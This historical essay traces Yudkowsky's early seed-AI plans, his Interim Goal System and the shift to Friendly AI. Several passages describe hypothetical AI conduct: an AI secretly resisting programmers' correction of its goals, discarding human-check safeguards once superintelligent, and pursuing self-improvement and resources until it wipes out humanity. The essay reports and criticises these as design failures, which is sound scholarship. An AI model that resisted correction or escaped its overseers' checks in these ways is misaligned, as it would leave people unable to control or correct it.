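Within months of founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky had dropped most of this plan. He explained in a note added to it that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the institute did not intend to work in the open. A private team would build the seed AI in three stages, with the older strategy as a fallback. This was a large reversal, because he had argued in the plan that a mind is too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He based the change on the theory in CaTAI 2 and had no experimental results to support it.

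Flare became optional. In April 2001 Brian Atkins, one of the institute's founders, told the Extropians that coding on the AI should begin late that year, probably in Python. He said the institute could "probably struggle along" if Flare never appeared.

The milestones Yudkowsky posted that August show what the team would have done first. The programmers would plan a single thought, which he called "choreographed", and it had to run on general machinery, with no special code to fake the result. The work would then split into separate tracks for concepts, thoughts and sequences of thoughts. For concepts, the programmers would write "three billiard balls" by hand, work up to "three sets of four billiard balls", and then try "number". Next they would delete "three" and see whether the AI could form it again from experience. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI partway along these tracks could learn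 tic-tac-toe.

All of this belonged to the first of the three stages, the attempt to reach general intelligence. In the second, the AI would learn to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. In the third, people would mostly teach it, until its skills reached human level or it acquired enough hardware to go further. The milestones also define a "hard takeoff" as a course of self-improvement that needs little further human help and doesn't stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would probably happen before the AI fully equalled a human, but for safety he wanted the team to assume that it could begin in any stage. He believed he knew enough to cause a hard takeoff but could not tell which parts were necessary, so he could not rule out a hard takeoff in an unfinished system.

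### What was built

The institute formally launched Flare in July 2001 with Dmitriy Myshkin as leader, but it apparently never became a usable language. In an overview, the Singularity Institute (2001) said the team was still working on the design and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. The Flare Project website later listed five people, including Yudkowsky, and still called the design "proposed". According to Timelines, the institute cancelled the project in 2003.

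The AI itself did not get that far. Yudkowsky wrote in LOGI, a few months after Atkins's date for the start of coding, that he would try to build a mind as soon as the institute found the money. In April 2003 he was still looking for "extremely bright programmers". No working Aicore or Elisson is known, and there is no sign that anyone produced the single choreographed thought. No seed AI had been built by the end of 2010, and neither had the nanotechnological weapons it was supposed to forestall.

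### Self-improvement in 2026

Part of the 1998 loop now exists, because AI systems do some of the work that produces better AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program and tests the new versions. Its score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. Unlike Elisson, such systems run on neural networks, whose abilities lie in billions of numbers set by training, not in concepts that people designed or thoughts they wrote in code. The networks learned to program well from human text and code, without a codic cortex. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the ordinary program around its network. To improve the network itself, an AI has to help people find a better way of training, and they then need a great deal of computing power to produce a new model. Yudkowsky could treat power as fixed while the AI rewrote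 itself, but it is now one of the main requirements of each step.

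## The goal system, and why Yudkowsky rejected it

An AI that keeps making itself more intelligent needs a basis for choosing what to do. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted programmers to let the AI reason its way to provisional goals instead of giving it fixed ones. He later concluded that this design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose.

### The Interim Goal System

The clearest surviving version of the argument comes from an exchange with Nick Bostrom in February 1999. Yudkowsky had written that a reasoning AI would arrive at its own goals regardless of the goals it started with, and that he had a formal result to prove it. Bostrom replied "What?!?", and Yudkowsky set out the steps of the argument for an AI that starts as a blank slate.

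Either at least one goal has nonzero value or every goal has zero value, and the AI does not know how likely each possibility is. If every goal has zero value, all the AI's options are equally good, so it can choose by considering only the possibility that some goal has nonzero value.

As an invented example, suppose action A would achieve 10 units of value if value exists, and action B would achieve 4. If the chance that value exists is 1%, A has an expected value of 0.1 and B of 0.04. If the chance is 99%, the figures are 9.9 and 3.96. A is better by the same ratio both times, so the AI can choose A without knowing the probability.

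Yudkowsky stressed that the AI would act as if some goal had value without having to believe it. He called the resulting goals "Interim" because they would hold until the AI discovered what was really valuable. The argument fails if the probability that some goal has value is exactly zero, since no action is then better than any other. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence becoming certain that nothing has value, in which case it would stop acting.

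The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if the AI already knows that A would achieve more than B. An AI that knows only that some unknown goal has value can't rank its options. If A is digging a canal, and canals are as likely to be bad as good under the unknown goal, the expected value of digging is zero, the same as doing nothing.

Yudkowsky saw this gap and tried to fill it with general knowledge. An AI that can reason about many subjects will have rules that apply to any goal, such as "thinking about a goal helps to achieve it". Thinking about the unknown goal then has positive value, even though nobody gave the AI an initial goal. He called this a trivial case. Two days later he mentioned a more important one, that a superintelligence would be more useful for achieving the unknown goal than the AI's current intelligence. That gives the AI a reason to become a superintelligence.

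Such rules favour only actions that would help with almost any goal. They give the AI a reason to become more intelligent, and likewise to acquire computers and energy, but no reason to keep people alive.

Yudkowsky was also inconsistent about whether the AI needed an initial goal. In September 1998 he told Rob Harris that a properly designed AI without goals would do nothing, so it would need at least one from the beginning. It had to be a goal that the AI could justify, reconsider and in principle have thought of by itself. By the time of the exchange with Bostrom, he was claiming that an AI could start with no goals and arrive at some.

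### The Prime Directive

The Prime Directive restricted the goals that programmers could give the AI. Damien Broderick, an Australian science-fiction writer and critic, quoted it on the Extropians list as "Never allow arbitrary, illogical, or untruthful goals to enter the AI." It was aimed mainly at Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that require robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority.

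Broderick thought the warning was unnecessary because nobody had ever taken the laws seriously, least of all Asimov. Yudkowsky responded with a passage in which Asimov recalled AI researchers telling him that the laws would make a good guide. Yudkowsky also worried that investors and managers might insist on such rules.

Broderick's better objection was that no limited mortal can know in advance what another mind will regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky conceded that the directive might not even be achievable and offered a blunter version. Programmers should use no coercions and no lies, triple-check the reasoning about goals and make sure the AI knows it is fallible. Otherwise they should "let the AI make up its own bloody mind".

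Another list member, Michael Lorrey, suggested telling the AI to pursue its own rational long-term interest, which he expected would lead it to treat others well. Yudkowsky rejected this too. He would accept a rule only if the AI could come up with it by itself, using only logic. Any other rule, he thought, was a coercion and would drive the AI insane. He wanted the AI to have no basic rules at all, whether to serve humans, itself or the truth.

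He used "insane" to mean that the imposed rule conflicted with the rest of the AI's reasoning. Programmers would have to enforce the rule with special code, then protect that code with more code. They could instead give the AI an Interim goal by explaining its benefits, and protect the goal by explaining it in more detail.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Comparative AI disasters*, imagined that he and Bostrom had each built an AI to the CaTAI design. Bostrom's AI has a built-in goal of maximising joy. Yudkowsky's has Interim goals, which he tied to pleasure and pain to make the comparison fair. At first the two AIs make practically the same choices. Then each redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky had just realised that this system would probably be one of the first things a seed AI replaced. Yudkowsky's AI can work out its goals again from what it knows, but Bostrom's finds a goal with no reasons attached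 and may discard it as a leftover from a bad design.

Spreading a goal through an AI's knowledge is a sensible precaution against losing it in a redesign, but the example doesn't show that an imposed goal is unstable in general. An AI that wants to maximise joy and understands its own redesign can see that dropping the goal would probably lead to less joy, so it has a reason to copy the goal into the new design.

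Yudkowsky's larger claim was that arbitrary goals would not survive rising intelligence. He argued in *Singularity Analysis* that "questions of morality are questions of truth", so goals with reasons behind them would keep gaining support as the AI learned more. If an arbitrary goal faded at any stage of the AI's growth, nothing would bring it back. He gave an 85% chance that there was a point at which logical goals became certain to win, at least for seed AIs that humans could design. Even without such a point, he thought it "near-certain" that they would win.

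He did not derive either estimate. His main precedent was that intelligent people often replace the goals evolution gave them with their own, but humans have many conflicting drives, and an AI need not have them. The claim also depends on morality being something an AI could discover the way it discovers facts. If it isn't, an AI could learn that its programmers had chosen its goal for no good reason and still pursue it.

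### Whether people would survive

The Prime Directive was about giving the AI sound goals, and Yudkowsky accepted that sound goals might be fatal to humanity. He reduced the matter to three questions about superintelligences: whether they would still need resources such as atoms, whether they would value humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed resources and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said he didn't have "the vaguest idea" of the answers.

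Yudkowsky had previously said that superintelligences would be ethical. He now admitted that he hadn't known what "ethical" meant, and that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He still opposed giving the AI human goals, which he called "incredibly dangerous" and unlikely to work. He said that he lived by a version of the Interim Goal System himself.

Yudkowsky did plan some safeguards. In March 1999 he quoted an unpublished section of CaTAI in which programmers give the AI precautions as items of knowledge. One was to have a human check any change to its goal system, because an AI with a slightly wrong goal would not want to change it back. The AI was to keep these precautions for as long as it could, which Yudkowsky admitted was close to an absolute command. But the precautions were justified only because the AI was fallible. He therefore expected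 them to lapse once it became superintelligent, which would leave people without their protection when the AI was most powerful.

### Brown's tool and Bostrom's initial goals

Billy Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting constraints on a self-modifying AI, so he proposed building a different kind of AI that would keep most of the CaTAI design, with three changes. The AI would have one goal, chosen by its makers, and would stop running once it achieved that goal. It would have no module for thinking about its own thought. It could write other programs but could not rewrite itself while running. Brown expected such a tool to improve more slowly than a seed AI but to be ready much sooner, perhaps in time to help people enhance their own intelligence before an AI took over.

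Yudkowsky replied that these features were too central to intelligence to leave out. A single goal would still need subgoals, and a fairly small search for them might turn up Interim goals as well. Reflexive reasoning was especially hard to remove, and he said EURISKO would "collapse in a heap" without its self-watching and self-improvement. He thought there was a basic trade-off between usefulness and predictability. He also argued that somebody would build a seed AI eventually, so the real questions were who would build it and when.

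Yudkowsky was right that Brown's boundaries were hard to draw, but he had little evidence that a useful tool had to cross them. His one example, EURISKO, relied on monitoring its own rules, which is very different from forming new ultimate goals. His argument that somebody else would build a seed AI is stronger, since Brown's tool would not prevent that. But it justifies building one first only if the builder expects a good result. Yudkowsky told Brown that he would trust an AI over either of them, but he had also said that he didn't know whether people would survive.

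Bostrom wanted to keep the seed AI and give it a starting value. He proposed that superintelligences have respect for human rights as a fundamental value, along with complete freedom to think about morality. If an objective morality existed, they would discover it and could change their values accordingly. Once they were intelligent enough not to make stupid mistakes, people could give them full control over their own motivations. He compared letting them change their goals before then to letting a small child experiment with dangerous drugs.

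Bostrom's starting value would do little harm if Yudkowsky was right about objective morality, because the AI would replace it, and if he was wrong, the AI would still respect human rights. Yudkowsky said he would be happy with that as an outcome of the debate, but would be "a lot happier" if programmers got the same result through the AI's knowledge. He worried that the AI would form its own Interim version of the goal with slightly different priorities, and that the two versions would conflict. That conflict is a possible design flaw, but a small one compared with the risk Bostrom was trying to cover.

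### From Interim goals to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky began to revise the argument a month later, announcing on 24 March 1999 that he had separated the Interim Goal System from objective morality. The AI would now assume only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" if they wished. He also restated the Prime Directive, which had banned arbitrary goals, as a rule that goals should be spread through the AI's knowledge, not concentrated in a few pieces of code. The new version still gave the AI no reason to care about people. In July he was still sending readers to the old sections for the case against Asimov's laws.

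The bigger change came in September 2000, four months after the rewritten CaTAI. Yudkowsky told a critic on the list that he had changed his mind in the past two years and now believed programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if life turned out to have no meaning. He still expected interim goals to appear, but thought the programmers could make them part of a coherent whole. He had adopted one set of goals for himself if life had meaning and another if it did not, which gave him some confidence that the same split would be stable in an AI. Bostrom had proposed something close to this nineteen months earlier. In the same message, Yudkowsky decided to write a web page about "Friendly AI".

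Two weeks later, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) asked list members how programmers could correct a mistake in an early AI's goals. Changing the goals would interfere with what the AI was trying to achieve, so it might resist, and might realise that it had to do so secretly. He was now worried that the AI would protect a badly chosen goal, whereas in 1998 he had expected such a goal to fade as the AI grew.

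The promised page grew into *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document launched on 15 June. It defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, saying that an AI able to make real-world plans should benefit humans and not harm them, however intelligent it became. Yudkowsky kept part of the Prime Directive. Designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and they should assume they could not restrain it by force.

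Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be able to correct its makers. Ideally it would do the friendly thing even if every programmer had misunderstood what that was. He illustrated part of this with an imaginary planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, so a friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and use it. The example works because the factions share an aim and disagree only about a fact. Many moral disputes aren't like that, and he admitted that he couldn't think of a real issue that people argued entirely in those terms.

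The document discusses a sceptic's story in which people ask an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. Yudkowsky pointed out that everyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly. He argued that designers might not have to compromise if an AI fully understood the judgement people use to see that. But the AI would also need a goal that made it act on that understanding.

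In February 2002, Yudkowsky still thought making a seed AI Friendly was a fairly small part of building one. He guessed that the work would be 80% general intelligence, 10% self-improvement and 10% Friendliness.

### The 2008 account

Yudkowsky told the story of his mistake in a series of essays in 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he describes the cancellation argument much as he had given it to Bostrom and lists some of its flaws. He had thought of value as a kind of substance, so that a meaningless life meant a value of zero. But if every outcome were worth 100, the options would also tie, because only differences between outcomes affect a choice. He had also assumed that any reasoning able to compel every possible mind must be what people mean by "right".

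*That Tiny Note of Discord* explains what made Yudkowsky reconsider in 2000. It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute, would probably feel that way, and Yudkowsky did not want him to regret his help. So Yudkowsky started working out how to give an AI a fallback morality, which forced him to think about morality in technical detail for the first time.

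This preference also undermines the arithmetic. In the earlier example, let A be building a superintelligence quickly and B be waiting. If value exists, A still scores 10 and B scores 4. If it doesn't, A scores −5 because it kills people who wanted to live, and B scores zero. At a 99% chance that value exists, A wins by 9.85 to 3.96. At a 1% chance, B wins by 0.04 to −4.85. The AI now needs to know the probability, because the case where value doesn't exist no longer cancels out.

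Yudkowsky's posts from the time support the main outline of the account in his essays. They contain the cancellation argument, and the September 2000 message describes the fallback. The posts don't confirm the motive, since that message doesn't mention Atkins or his wishes. The essays also make the change look simpler than it was, because they leave out the March 1999 revision and Bostrom's suggestion of a starting value. Yudkowsky wrote the account of his early argument from memory because he found his old work too painful to read.

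In 2000 Yudkowsky had only added default goals to the old system. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he fully rejected it later, after drafting LOGI, though he was unsure of the exact order and year. While writing a science-fiction story, he came to see intelligence as one kind of "optimization process", something that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Such a process could steer toward any outcome, depending on its design, so intelligence alone would not lead an AI to the right goal.

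He then saw that his old goal system would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", and wiped out humanity in the process. This follows from the original derivation, in which the AI can value only what would help with an unknown goal. If no such goal exists, the AI keeps collecting generic tools forever.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had "never quite admitted" to himself that the design would definitely and pointlessly kill everyone. That fits the 1998 text, where he accepted that humanity might die but supposed that this would serve some real good.

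Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, described realising that nature could still kill him even if he did everything he was supposed to do. He had to stop and admit that he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. One reader, using Yudkowsky's own phrase, dated this to "late 2002", which would place it less than a year after he put Friendliness at 10% of the work. In the comments, the AI researcher Shane Legg objected that solving Friendliness first would take so long that somebody else would build a powerful AI in the meantime. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness could not be a separate part: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI."

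### What he disowned

On his personal website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." This includes every version of CaTAI, as well as GISAI and *Creating Friendly AI*, the 2001 document in which he had tried to correct the original goal system. Participants in the forum thread *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ* said that his later proposal, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", had largely replaced *Creating Friendly AI*. Under that proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Some people at the institute still believed that the 2001 document made points they could not find elsewhere.

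LOGI, a 2002 paper, falls just outside the cut-off. A reader quoted another version of the notice, in which 2002 and 2003 were "an iffy call". In a stricter statement that does cover LOGI, Yudkowsky said he considered everything dated 2002 or earlier completely obsolete and no longer thought LOGI's theory useful for building an AI from scratch.

Yudkowsky still accepted parts of LOGI in July 2006. He wrote that it was still "a decent hypothesis" about how human intelligence evolved. He no longer liked its repeated description of intelligence as "complex", because the word explained nothing unless he could say how. But he still defended its distinction between weak and strong self-improvement and thought it should be possible to build a mind capable of the strong kind.
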